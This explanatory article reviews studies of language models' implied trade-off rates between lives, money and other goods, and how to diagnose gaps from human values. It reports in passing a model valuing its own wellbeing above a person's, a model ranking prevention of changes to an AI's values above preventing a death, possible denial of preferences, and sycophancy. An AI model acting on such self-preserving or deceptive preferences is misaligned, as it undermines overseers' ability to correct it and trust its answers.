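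Small changes in the gap can also change the rate substantially. With a slope of 0.5, narrowing the gap from 1.15 to 0.8 cuts the rate from ten to five. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions, altered the punctuation or relabelled the options. This is good evidence that the ranking of outcomes is stable, but weaker evidence that the rates are, because they can halve or double while the correlation stays high.

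A person trade-off avoids some of these problems because respondents give the switch point themselves. Fitted curves, by contrast, can give a rate that the model never directly confirmed. If no number tested makes the model switch groups, the curves still produce a switch point by extrapolation. The usual formulas for turning person trade-offs into health weights also assume that saving 100 people is worth 100 times as much as saving one, so they can't use a rate that changes with the number of people.

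### What GPT-4o's choices implied

In the 2025 results, GPT-4o's trade-off rates ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Lives in Nigeria ranked highest of the eleven countries, each worth roughly 20 American lives. In the comparison by religion, one atheist's life equalled about ten Christian lives. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

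Other questions in the study were about giving quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to particular individuals rather than saving groups of people. GPT-4o's choices implied that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. But the prompts referred to the model as "you", which is ambiguous. In a smaller test by a critic of the study, GPT-4o mini valued QALYs for "you" much more when the prompt didn't specify that "you" meant an AI assistant. Without that note, the model may not have interpreted "you" as an AI.

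GPT-4o is now an old model, so its rates are mainly of historical interest. The researchers didn't ask a human sample the same questions, so the rates can't show whether GPT-4o differed from people. The researchers called the biases morally concerning because the rates don't weight every life equally.

### Newer models

The same method still finds orderly preferences in models from 2026. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, applied it to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes concerned religions, countries, animal species and government policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

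These figures measure how well a single ranking explains a model's choices. They don't show how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another, and a model that valued all lives equally could also be highly predictable.

An independent blogger used a similar method to calculate rates between other groups of people for several models released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person was worth an eighth as much as saving a Black person. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for most racial groups, but a value for white people about a twentieth as high. Grok 4 Fast's rates were close to equal for race and sex. Rates between men and women were usually less extreme than those between racial groups. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices implied that a man was worth about two-thirds as much as a woman.

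This was an informal exercise without a human sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but one result reveals a problem with the method. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other category of immigrant and "illegal aliens" less than almost any other group, though the two labels describe largely the same people. The method must therefore be at least partly measuring the tone of the label, and a rate between "Americans" and "Nigerians" could have the same problem.

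### Good news or a choice of whom to save

The most serious criticism of the 2025 rates is that models had to say which state of the world they preferred, rather than decide whom to save. A model could treat the two options as pieces of news and pick the more welcome one.

The difference matters because news also carries information about the rest of the world. Suppose someone is asked whether they would rather hear that a Nigerian or an American has recovered from malaria. Malaria is common in Nigeria but rare in the United States, so news of the American's recovery might point to an outbreak. The person could therefore prefer the news about the Nigerian and still think that both patients had an equal claim to treatment.

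A critic who reran the published code tested this explanation with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An original question might offer a choice between 600 Christians surviving a terminal illness and 500 Muslims surviving one. The critic's version also stated what happened to the other group, so that either 600 Christians survived and 500 Muslims died, or the reverse. Both models then showed much weaker preferences between religions and nationalities, although the rates still weren't exactly equal.

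Mazeika replied that his team had deliberately asked about states of the world. Terminal illness occurs everywhere, he said, so someone who learns of a case in one country can infer little else about that country. The team had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", which hardly changed the utilities. He argued that this wording makes it clear enough that the model is choosing between two groups.

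The reply deals well with the malaria example but doesn't explain why the rates shrank when the prompt stated who would die. The more explicit version is better for learning what a model would do with a scarce treatment. It is also closer to a person trade-off, in which respondents know that one group will go without.

Mazeika also reported that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering. He compared the quick answers to a person's intuitions and the reasoned ones to considered judgement. He gave no figures in that reply, so it is unclear how much the rates changed. If they changed a lot, the published rates are a poor guide to how a reasoning model would rank patients, but they may still apply where a developer has turned reasoning off to save time or money.

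Critics also questioned whether such answers predict real decisions. A rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life could mean that GPT-4o would give biased advice in a military crisis, recommend charities in Japan over those in the United States, or accept more deaths among American workers if it ran a company. The study tested none of these situations. Simulating them and changing only the nationalities would be a better test.

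### When "no preference" is an option

A model that is indifferent between two groups still has to answer A or B in a forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often repeated one letter in such cases. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick A whichever outcome A stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this pattern into an even split, which the researchers treat as indifference. Utilities from the averaged answers also predicted other choices better, which supports their interpretation.

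In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how a model's answers change when it can state indifference. They gave GPT-4o every pair of the same eleven countries in both orders and repeated the test three times. One version used a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, as in the 2025 study, but chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent bias came largely from the question format. They averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so their results confirm that GPT-4o ranks countries when forced to choose but don't reproduce the ten-to-one rate.

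Human surveys that don't offer a coin toss have a similar problem. But the neutral answer doesn't prove that GPT-4o is unbiased. It may have learned that "No preference" is the proper response to questions about the value of different nationalities, and a slight leaning could still decide its choice when it has to pick someone.

Changing the group sizes would help separate these explanations. A model that values all lives equally should have no preference between ten people from one country and ten from another, but it should prefer saving 20 people to saving ten, wherever they live. If it still answers "No preference", it is avoiding the comparison. If it switches to the larger group just as readily whichever country that group is from, it is much more convincing that the model weighs the lives equally. A useful report would give the share of neutral answers at each pair of numbers, as well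 as the rate from a forced choice.

### How the task changes the rate

Models rarely face such choices in isolation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared the bare question with versions in which the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. They set the task in a line before the question and, in a line after the options, asked the model to reason within that task. The model could write up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing A or B.

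The researchers tested five models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, saving animals, and stopping someone from shutting down or altering the AI. Each model compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each of the five settings, giving 122,500 answers.

The broad ranking hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was high partly because the list contained some very easy comparisons, such as curing Alzheimer's disease against a nuclear war. The order was less stable within a single subject, and 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of settings.

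Trhlik and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one outcome to another by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the highest ratio across the five settings by the lowest. The median result, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. It ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so more capable models weren't always more stable.

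The ratios they call exchange rates compare utilities, not numbers of lives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that preventing a death in region A has a utility of 3 and preventing one in region B has a utility of 2. The ratio is 1.5, but on the logarithmic curve from the 2025 study, with a slope of 1, preventing one death in region A would be worth as much as preventing about 2.7 (e¹) in region B. The ratio also depends on which outcome has a utility of zero. If the zero point were one unit lower, the utilities would be 4 and 3, and the ratio would fall to 1.33 although no choice had changed. The earlier method doesn't have this problem, because only differences between utilities affect its rates.

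Utilities close to zero can exaggerate the shifts. If an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.2, every ratio that divides by it halves. Random variation adds to the effect, since the highest of five estimates will be above the lowest even if the setting makes no difference. Still, the task seems to matter more than incidental wording. In a separate test, the same researchers asked models which countries were better on traits such as culture or democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task led to significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the prompt.

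Ratios between a life and a sum of money were somewhat steadier, shifting by a factor of 1.84 for $1 million and 1.93 for $100 million. These ratios don't give a value of a statistical life (VSL), because a model's utility for money doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the amount, and the question was about receiving money, not paying for safety.

A change of task can also reverse a choice. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

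A model may have preferences despite these shifts. People also write differently for a newspaper and for Reddit, and the model may have been imitating a typical author. But in that case, a rate from a bare question poorly predicts what the model will choose when doing a particular job. A hospital should test its triage assistant with realistic patient notes and instructions.

### Whether the preferences affect anything else

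Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They asked each model to write essays, funding proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people from a named country. For each task, the model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was for.

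Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided contests, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Offering to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than offering nothing. The models could have done better, since entries written after a plea for extra effort won 76.8% of contests against ordinary ones. Entries written with a harmful cause as the prize won 40.5% of contests against entries written for no prize, so the purpose of the work could affect its quality.

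This weakens the idea that models pursue their rankings as goals. It doesn't show that the rankings are harmless, because writing a better essay is very different from choosing between patients. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' advice on donations followed their measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found some agreement too when they replaced forced choices with open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

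The same doubt applies to human surveys. What matters for a comparison is whether the model will face choices like those in the test.

### Driverless cars

The studies so far have no matching human answers. The Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash, provides a large set of human answers. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The characters in the crashes differed in age, sex, number and other features.

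The researchers measured how much each feature changed the chance of being spared. For age, the effect is

effect of youth = P(spared if young) − P(spared if old)

averaged over the other features. It came to 49 percentage points, which corresponds to sparing the young characters about three times in four.

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave dilemmas of the same kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's priorities, such as sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences were often more extreme. In a study of about 50 models, Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) found that larger open models tended to be closer to human judgements, while newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones.

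A difference in probability doesn't give an exchange rate between lives. Suppose one model would spare a young person over one older person but not over two, and another would spare the young person over as many as 20. If each dilemma has one person on either side, both models always spare the young person and show an effect of 100 percentage points. Only dilemmas with unequal numbers of people could distinguish them.

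Random answers, by contrast, shrink the measured effect without changing the switch point. If coin tosses replace half of a model's answers, an effect of 100 points falls to 50. This could explain part of the gap between models and people. In the life-story experiment, GPT-5.4 repeated its own choices far more reliably than people did, and a model with the same rate as people but fewer random answers would look more extreme on the Moral Machine's measure.

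The human data are also a poor baseline for most purposes. Visitors chose to take part and tended to be young, male and educated, and a crash involving a driverless car differs from a decision about medical care. The comparison can still show whether a feature moves a model's choices in the same direction as people's, but not whether the model would save one child over three adults or over thirty.

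### Kidneys and other scarce treatments

The kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues is a better match for decisions about patients, since people and models saw the same pairs. Models often prioritized patients' characteristics very differently than people did, and they rarely chose to toss a coin, even when they could. Training on a small number of human examples often made the models' choices more consistent and brought their use of the coin toss closer to people's.

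The lack of coin tosses contrasts with GPT-4o's answers about nationality, where it chose the neutral option every time. This may be because few people would defend choosing a patient by nationality, while a patient's drinking habits might affect how long a new kidney lasts, which is a reason to prefer one patient. A model's neutrality on one feature therefore doesn't predict its neutrality on another.

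These choices can be compared directly with human ones, but like the Moral Machine's effects, they don't give a trade-off rate. Respondents choose which of two patients gets a single kidney, so their answers don't show how many heavy drinkers they would leave untreated to save one patient who doesn't drink. To find that number, a researcher would have to offer a choice between treating two groups and vary the size of one, as in a person trade-off.

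### Which results have a human counterpart

| Model result | Matching human evidence | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rates between nationalities, races or religions | None in these studies | Distance from equal weight |
| An AI's wellbeing against a person's | None in these studies | No gap from a human rate |
| Changes in utility ratios between tasks | None in these studies | Whether a result from one task holds in another |
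| Effects of age, sex and number in car crashes | Moral Machine visitors' decisions | Whether a feature changes choices in the same direction |
| Choices between kidney patients | People's choices for the same pairs | Agreement on patients and on coin tosses |

None of these results can be compared directly with the person trade-off figures for illness or the rates for saving people of different ages. The age data would be the easiest to use in a new test, because the human question is simple and already has a number of people on each side. A researcher could ask a model Cropper and colleagues' question, with 200 people aged 20 on one side and a varying number aged 60 on the other. The researcher could then divide the number at which the model switches its choice by 200 and compare the result with the human median.

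If fitted utilities were used instead, the result could depend on the number of people saved. Suppose, with invented values, that a model's curve has a = 1 and b = 2 for 20-year-olds, and a = 1.1 and b = 0 for 60-year-olds. Saving one 20-year-old is then as good as saving 6.2 people aged 60, but saving 200 20-year-olds is as good as saving 761 people aged 60, a rate of 3.8. With a human rate of seven, the comparison ratio would be 0.88 for one person and 0.54 for 200. Only the second ratio is a fair comparison, because the survey asked about 200 people.

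Parra-Mujica and colleagues' vaccine survey could provide a second test. Researchers would have to specify in the prompt whether each person works, since employment affected the human answers, and that whoever doesn't get the vaccine will die. Without that second detail, the model might again be choosing between two pieces of news.

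## Working out what a gap between model and human rates means

A model that would spend three times as much as people to prevent a death may value life more than they do. It may also tend to answer yes, ignore how many deaths a programme prevents, or have nothing else to spend money on. Each of these can produce a comparison ratio of 3, but they call for different responses.

### The order of diagnosis

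A researcher who finds a gap should ask four questions in this order:

1. Does the model have a trade-off rate at all?
2. Does the gap survive changes of wording and task?
3. Is the gap larger than the disagreement among human estimates?
4. Does it reflect the model's values, or something else?

If the answer to any of the first three is no, there is not yet a gap for values to explain.

A model has a rate if its share of yes answers falls as the cost rises and it answers much the same way when asked again. Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a rate when it has none. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing an option. When researchers asked directly for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

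A neutral answer is right at the switch point, where the model's rate makes the two options equal. If the neutral answers cluster around one cost, with yes below it and no above it, the model has a rate. If they appear at every cost, the model either has no rate or is avoiding the comparison.

For the second question, suppose four wordings give comparison ratios of 3.2, 2.6, 1.9 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the other examples below unless a source is named.) Their average on a logarithmic scale is about 1.9, but the model's rate is below the human rate under the last wording, so the result should be reported as the whole range. If all four ratios were between 2 and 4, the gap would have held across all the wordings. At least one version should have the model spend a simulated budget, since what it does may differ from what it says.

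The third question requires more than one human baseline. If a model's value of a statistical life (VSL) is $15 million, it is 1.8 times the OECD's figure for the United States but only 1.2 times the Department of Transportation's. With a margin of 1.5 times the baseline, the researcher's choice of baseline determines whether the model's VSL counts as matching the human one. At $50 million, the ratio is 5.9 or 4, which is outside the margin with either baseline. If the largest corrections for publication bias are right, however, even a VSL of $10 million is several times too high.

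### Seven explanations and how to separate them

The fourth question has several possible answers, and more than one can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test that separates it from its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | Yes at almost any cost | Ask whether to reject the programme, and see if the model still answers yes |
| Weak response to quantity | A high rate for one death and a low rate for many | Keep the cost fixed and change the number of deaths prevented |
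| No budget of its own | Rates that are too high for every good, even those unrelated to safety | State a budget and what else it could buy |
| Recall of official figures | Almost the same VSL whatever the income or hazard | Change the facts so that the official figure no longer applies |
| Unrepresentative training population | A match with one group of people, such as the well educated | Compare the model with each group separately |
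| Trained caution about life | A gap that appears only when the prompt mentions death | Describe a similar stake as injury or damage |
| Different weighting of values | A gap that holds across wordings and in the model's actions | Use the estimated weights to predict choices in a new task |

**Agreement bias.** Changing the order of "yes" and "no" doesn't remove a bias towards the word "yes" itself, because the word means approval in both orders. This is a real risk. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites evidence that bias often attaches to an option's label more than to its position. Reversing the question is a better test. Suppose that at $300 per resident, a model answers yes 90% of the time when asked whether a town should approve a programme, and yes 40% of the time when asked whether the town should reject it. If a share k of its answers are automatic yeses,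 and it otherwise favours the programme with probability p, then

yes to approving = k + (1 − k)p

yes to rejecting = k + (1 − k)(1 − p)

The two shares add up to 1 + k, so k is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3, and p is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.86. The model favours the programme at this cost, though slightly less than its 90% yes rate would imply. If it had answered yes to both questions 90% of the time, k would be 0.8 and p would be 0.5, so it would have no preference. The calculation assumes that k is the same for both questions.

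Alexander and Kling connect this problem with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A researcher can check for it by saying in half the prompts that the user supports the programme and in the other half that the user opposes it.

If a model responds weakly to quantity, the gap between its rate and the human rate depends on how many deaths the question involves. Suppose people would spend $10 million for each death prevented, while a model would spend $30 million to prevent one death and $40 million to prevent ten. The comparison ratio is 3 for one death and 0.4 for ten. Researchers would conclude that the model overvalues life if they asked only about one death, and that it undervalues life if they asked only about ten.

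A model may spend too much on preventing deaths because it has no budget, because it was trained to be cautious, or because its values differ from people's. A person who pays $300 for safety has $300 less for everything else, but a model gives up nothing. Developers also train models to avoid harmful answers, which could make a model reluctant to let any cost outweigh a death. Asking the model about several goods helps to tell these explanations apart. The table shows the comparison ratios that each would produce on its own.

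| Question | No budget | Trained caution | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a death | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prevent serious injuries | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shorten a commute | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Prevent a death, with a stated budget | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Real results will be less clear-cut. There is also little direct evidence on whether training makes models more cautious about life. The closest comes from Zhou and Ackerman, who found that models wrote worse competition entries when winning would fund a harmful cause that developers had probably trained them to avoid. Training may therefore affect more than refusals, but this doesn't show that it raises a model's VSL.

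Testing the same model before its safety training would be a more direct check, but Abdel Haq and colleagues warn that a model without later training may not handle choices between two options consistently. If the caution appears in every wording and in the model's actions, it is consistent with the last explanation, because training has changed how the model weighs life against money.

**Recall of official figures.** A researcher can set the question in a fictional country with an average income of $20,000. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, it should be about a quarter of the figure for a country where the average is $80,000. A model that still gives $10 million is probably repeating the American figure. Recalled rules are harder to detect than recalled numbers. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass all their tests by recommending a fixed share of income, reduced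 for distance. Adding a fact that this rule ignores, such as the household's debts, would help expose it.

**An unrepresentative training population.** Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate two errors in simulated consumers. The model may represent the wrong people, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. For people who fall into groups, the difference between the true average and the simulated one is

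Σ (true share − simulated share) × true value + Σ simulated share × (true value − simulated value)

where each sum runs over the groups. Suppose half of a town is poor and would pay $60 for a safety programme, and half is rich and would pay $140, so the average is $100. A model's answers reflect a population that is 20% poor and 80% rich, and it also overstates each group's value by 30%, at $78 and $182. Its average is $161. The formula attributes $24 of the $61 gap to the wrong mix of people and $37 to wrong answers. Correcting the mix lowers the model's average only to $130, because reweighting can't fix answers that are wrong within each group.

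Tigre and Souto cite research in which models trained on human feedback agreed more with the opinions of liberal, well-educated, higher-income and nonreligious Americans. GPT-5.4 may also reflect an unrepresentative population, which could explain why it values a longer life differently from people. Giving the model respondents' personal details did not close this gap, but those details left out income and education, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

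**Different values.** To show that a language model weighs values differently, its estimated weights should also predict what it does elsewhere. Passing the other tests isn't enough, because nobody can list every alternative explanation. Abels and colleagues show how to test this with a method that estimates preferences alongside faults such as short-sighted planning, which can make a model look selfish when it has only failed to think ahead. Behavioural models fitted to one of their games still had some power to predict choices in the others.

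### A constant multiple

A model's rates sometimes differ from people's by about the same multiple on every question. If a model would spend three times as much as people on each of ten safety programmes, it ranks the programmes just as people do. If a human survey has established that multiple, dividing the model's values by three corrects them.

In tests by Cedro and colleagues, Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted small sums for most inconveniences, while Claude and GPT-4o generally required more. Five of the six models also priced an hour's wait similarly to a five-kilometre walk, which takes about an hour. Their relative prices for these two inconveniences therefore made sense, even though the amounts differed widely between models.

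If a model's values are all the same multiple of people's, that suggests a cause that affects every answer, such as the model having no budget. Researchers should check that the multiple is constant before using it to correct the model's values. Claude Sonnet 5's values for cleaner rivers ranged from 2.8 to 5.6 times people's, so dividing them all by four would still leave errors of up to about 40%.

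### A different response to income or numbers

Other gaps change with the question, so no single ratio describes them. Suppose people's VSL rises in proportion to income, while the model's rises with the square of income:

| Income | People's VSL | Model's VSL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $5 million | $2.5 million | 0.5 |
| $80,000 | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |
| $160,000 | $20 million | $40 million | 2 |

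A researcher who tested only an income of $80,000 would report perfect agreement, even though the model's rates give poor households half the protection they would choose for themselves and rich households twice as much as they want. Dividing the model's rates by a constant can't correct both errors, so the report should give the income elasticities for the model and for people, along with the ratio of their rates at each income.

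A model's values can differ from people's by a constant multiple, or because the model responds differently to income or to the number of people saved. Plotting the model's values against people's on logarithmic scales helps distinguish the two. A constant multiple moves the line up or down but leaves its slope at 1, while a different response to income or numbers changes the slope.

### Too little variation between simulated people

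A model can also be right on average but wrong about how much people differ. This matters when researchers use it to simulate a population instead of surveying one, as some now do. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from one real European Social Survey respondent's recorded attributes. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as these people, then compared the models' answers with the real ones.

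The simulated answers were more typical than real ones. They correlated with the average answer for people with the same attributes at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for real respondents' answers. They correlated with the answers of the person they were supposed to imitate at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

The recorded attributes explained 19% of the variation in real people's answers. In the simulated answers, they explained 70% of the variation for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini, amounts equal to 62% and 47% of all human variation. Gemini's total variation was therefore almost 90% of the human total. But among people with the same attributes, answers varied only about a third as much in Gemini's simulation as in reality, and a fifth as much in GPT-5-mini's. A researcher who checked only Gemini's total variation could easily miss this shortfall.

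Running the model repeatedly with the same attributes doesn't make up for the missing variation, because it added only 12% as much variation as the attributes leave unexplained in real people. Simulated answers to the 15 questions also varied along only about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for real answers.

Suchecki and Florès conclude that the models apply a simple rule to a few cues. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with about a third in people's. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the next most influential one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions. Adding more detail about each person may therefore make the answers more predictable without making them more individual.

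Part of the variation in human answers is noise, which a model shouldn't be expected to reproduce. Suchecki and Florès allowed for this by assuming that human answers were much less reliable, and the attributes still explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in the human ones. The study tested only two models and asked about attitudes, so the size of the effect may differ for trade-off rates. But *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found a similar lack of variation in simulated life satisfaction. All six models in that study still reproduced one human pattern, in which satisfaction varies more among people on low incomes.

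Too little variation among simulated people can badly distort a forecast. Suppose the amounts residents would pay for a safety programme are spread evenly between $20 and $180, with an average of $100. Simulated residents have the same average, but all would pay between $90 and $110. If the programme costs each resident $80, every simulated resident supports it, but only about 63% of real residents do. The comparison ratio is 1 because the averages match, so the researcher also has to compare the spread. A model that advises one household doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need to represent everyone.

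### Diagnosing four published results

The two newest models that Alexander and Kling tested valued cleaner rivers four to six times as highly as people did on average. The models' rates are clear, and the human averages are precise enough that survey error can't explain the gap. The high values might still depend on the question format, because these two models were tested with only one. A habit of saying yes at any price can't be the main cause, because the share of yes answers fell to 0% for one model and 8% for the other. But a bias toward yes that fades as the price rises could still have raised the values.

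Trained caution about life doesn't explain the high values, since nobody dies in the river scenarios. The lack of a budget is a better explanation. Repeating the survey with a list of the household's other expenses would test this. Until someone runs that test, the high values aren't good evidence that the models give the environment more weight than people do.

GPT-5.4 has a stable rate for trading income against length of life, but it puts a higher relative value on length of life when it reasons before answering. Reasoning raised the comparison ratio from 1.44 to 2.26, mostly because the weight on income fell by 30%. The weight on length of life rose by only 10%. Noise can't explain the fall in the weight on income, because the model's answers were slightly less random when it reasoned.

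The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 value life more. The model may treat both incomes in a pair as comfortable and then decide on other grounds. If so, a wider range of incomes should restore some of the weight it gives to income. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest instead that such trade-offs rely more on intuition than deliberation. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also reason before they answer, but their rates were only 42% and 21% above people's, so reasoning doesn't always have so large an effect.

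The rates between nationalities fail at the second question. GPT-4o's preferences disappeared when Khan and colleagues offered it a neutral answer, and shrank in a critic's test that stated who would die. Even the direction of any bias is uncertain. The 2025 rates put Nigerian and Pakistani lives above American ones, while other research has reported a bias towards rich countries. Trhlik and colleagues found some support for the latter but concluded that it isn't a dependable feature of models' preferences.

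The third question can't be answered without matching human data. When there is none, the natural standard is equal weight for every life, but a ten-to-one rate may exaggerate the bias if the model's choices barely depend on the number of people saved. The rates are a good reason to test a model before it helps to allocate treatment, but they don't show how the model would allocate it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 approved every river policy in the first round, whatever the price, so the diagnosis stops at the first question. The model named modest sums when asked for the highest acceptable tax, so its approvals don't mean that it puts an unlimited value on clean water. Agreement bias is a likely explanation, and asking whether to reject each policy would test it. A model that always approves can also do misleadingly well on tests of scope, because it never gives a larger improvement a lower value.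 Alexander and Kling avoided part of this problem by not scoring comparisons in which both values were above the highest tax.

### Why agreement needs the same diagnosis

A ratio close to 1 can also be misleading. The model may have repeated a published figure, or the researcher may have tested the one income at which the model and people happen to agree. Two faults may cancel out, for example if a yes-bias raises the model's rate and a weak response to quantity lowers it.

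A bias that the model shares with people is harder to detect. Survey respondents often offer little more money for twice as large a reduction in risk, and a model that learned from human writing might do the same. The comparison ratio would then be close to 1 for both reductions, even though neither the people nor the model responded properly to their size. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether models recover people's preferences or reproduce their biases. They suggest testing models on problems where the best decision is known and people often get it wrong. A model that makes the same mistakes on these problems has probably learned people's biases.

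A model that matches people on one good may not match them on another. Tigre and Souto cite a study of laptops in which GPT-3.5's willingness to pay was 64–90% of people's for storage and memory, but about three times people's for a built-in projector. Buyers have written far more about memory than about laptop projectors, which may explain the difference. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and GPT-4o came close to the human figure for the projector, but it is still worth checking newer models on more than one good.

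### What a wrong rate costs

Suppose a town has $60 million to spend on one of two safety programmes, each of which would cost the full amount. Crash barriers would prevent six deaths. A new junction would prevent three deaths and save drivers time worth $45 million. If neither programme is worth its cost, the town returns the money to taxpayers. The residents' VSL is $10 million, but the town relies on a model whose VSL may be too high or too low by a factor of three.

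| VSL used | Value of barriers | Value of junction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $75 million | Junction |
| $30 million | $180 million | $135 million | Barriers |
| $3.3 million | $20 million | $55 million | Neither |

With the high VSL, the town builds the barriers instead of the junction. This prevents three more deaths but gives up $45 million of saved time. That is $15 million per death, and the residents would have paid only $10 million. With the low VSL, the town builds nothing, and three people die even though the residents would have paid to prevent their deaths. By the residents' own values, each mistake costs the town $15 million.

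The junction is worth more than the barriers if the VSL is below $15 million, and worth its cost if the VSL is above $5 million. A model with a smaller error, giving a comparison ratio between 0.5 and 1.5, would therefore have made the right choice. The limits would differ for other programmes.

The effect of a gap also depends on what the programmes do and which values the model raises. If both programmes only prevented deaths, the barriers would come first at any VSL, because they prevent more deaths for the same money. If the model tripled both the VSL and the value of drivers' time, the barriers would be worth $180 million and the junction $225 million. The town would correctly choose the junction, but the model's rates would also justify building it at a cost of $200 million.
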